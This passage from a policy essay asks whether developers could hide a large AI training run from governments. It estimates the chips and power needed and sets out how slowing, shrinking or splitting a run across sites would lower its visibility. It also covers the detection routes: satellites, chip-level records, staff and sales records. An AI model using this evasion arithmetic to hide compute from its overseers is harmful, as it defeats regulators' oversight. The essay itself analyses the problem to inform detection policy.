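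Disclosure laws could also encourage some secrecy. California requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it, so a company can avoid publishing one by keeping the model internal. The duty to assess internal use makes that less attractive, but it does not give the public the same information.

Companies can also voluntarily disclose a good deal about a closed model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers biological, chemical and hacking risks and the company's security practices, although users could not download the model. But such disclosure depends on the company's choice, and Meta has said nothing about Muse Wonder's performance. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes restrictions on open models, would accept requiring developers to have outsiders test the most advanced ones before release and to share the findings with government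 institutes.

### Could anyone hide a large training run?

A company that keeps its weights private and files its reports is acting lawfully. Covert development means hiding the work from the government, as Iraq did with its weapons programme. A reporting law doesn't help if officials don't know whom to ask, so they would have to find the project through its chips, power supply or staff.

The power needed for a large training run is hard to hide. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100 chip, about 29,000 chips would need 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 41 megawatts, as much as a town with tens of thousands of homes. A data centre that size needs a grid connection or its own generators, and satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment.

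Satellite images can't easily show whether a data centre's chips are answering customers or training a secret model. Large AI companies already have several data centres, so power use and buildings are better clues to an unknown project than to an undeclared training run at a known company. To detect an undeclared run, inspectors would need records from the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing, which an inspector could later check against the developer's account of its training. Gomes likewise wants chips to produce a signed record of every run above a threshold, but accepts that older chips without this ability would keep working for years.

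Staff are another source of information, because training a leading model takes many specialists, and some of them change employers or object to what they see. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A state project could keep its staff quieter than a company could, but outsiders may notice the silence, as Flyorov did when papers on fission stopped appearing in journals.

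A developer can make a training run much less visible by slowing it down, using less computation or splitting it between sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 1,000 days needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary data centre. A 100-day run would need the same chips and power if a better training method cut the computation to 10²⁵ operations. Splitting a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations equally between ten sites would also bring each site down to that size.

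Splitting a training run across locations used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps and then combine their changes. With eight groups, it trained a small language model as well as ordinary training did, with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on several continents. By BIS's formula, this run took 6 × 10²² operations, about 1,700 times fewer than 10²⁶. It shows that distributed training works, but not that anyone could train a leading model this way.

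Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change the total number of chips it needs. A developer with 2,900 chips at each of ten sites still has to buy 29,000, so sales records can reveal a project that wouldn't show up in electricity bills. Those records are weaker evidence if the developer uses smuggled chips or many older ones. A slower run needs fewer chips, but a model that took 1,000 days to train would probably be well behind the best public ones by the time it was finished.

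Unlike the pseudonymous gun designers, a small group hiding such a training run would need thousands of expensive processors. A government or a very large company could hide one more easily because it already has the processors. But an American company would have to deceive its regulators and keep its own staff quiet, and it would have little to gain, since the rules it would be avoiding have so far let it choose whether to publish its weights or keep them private.
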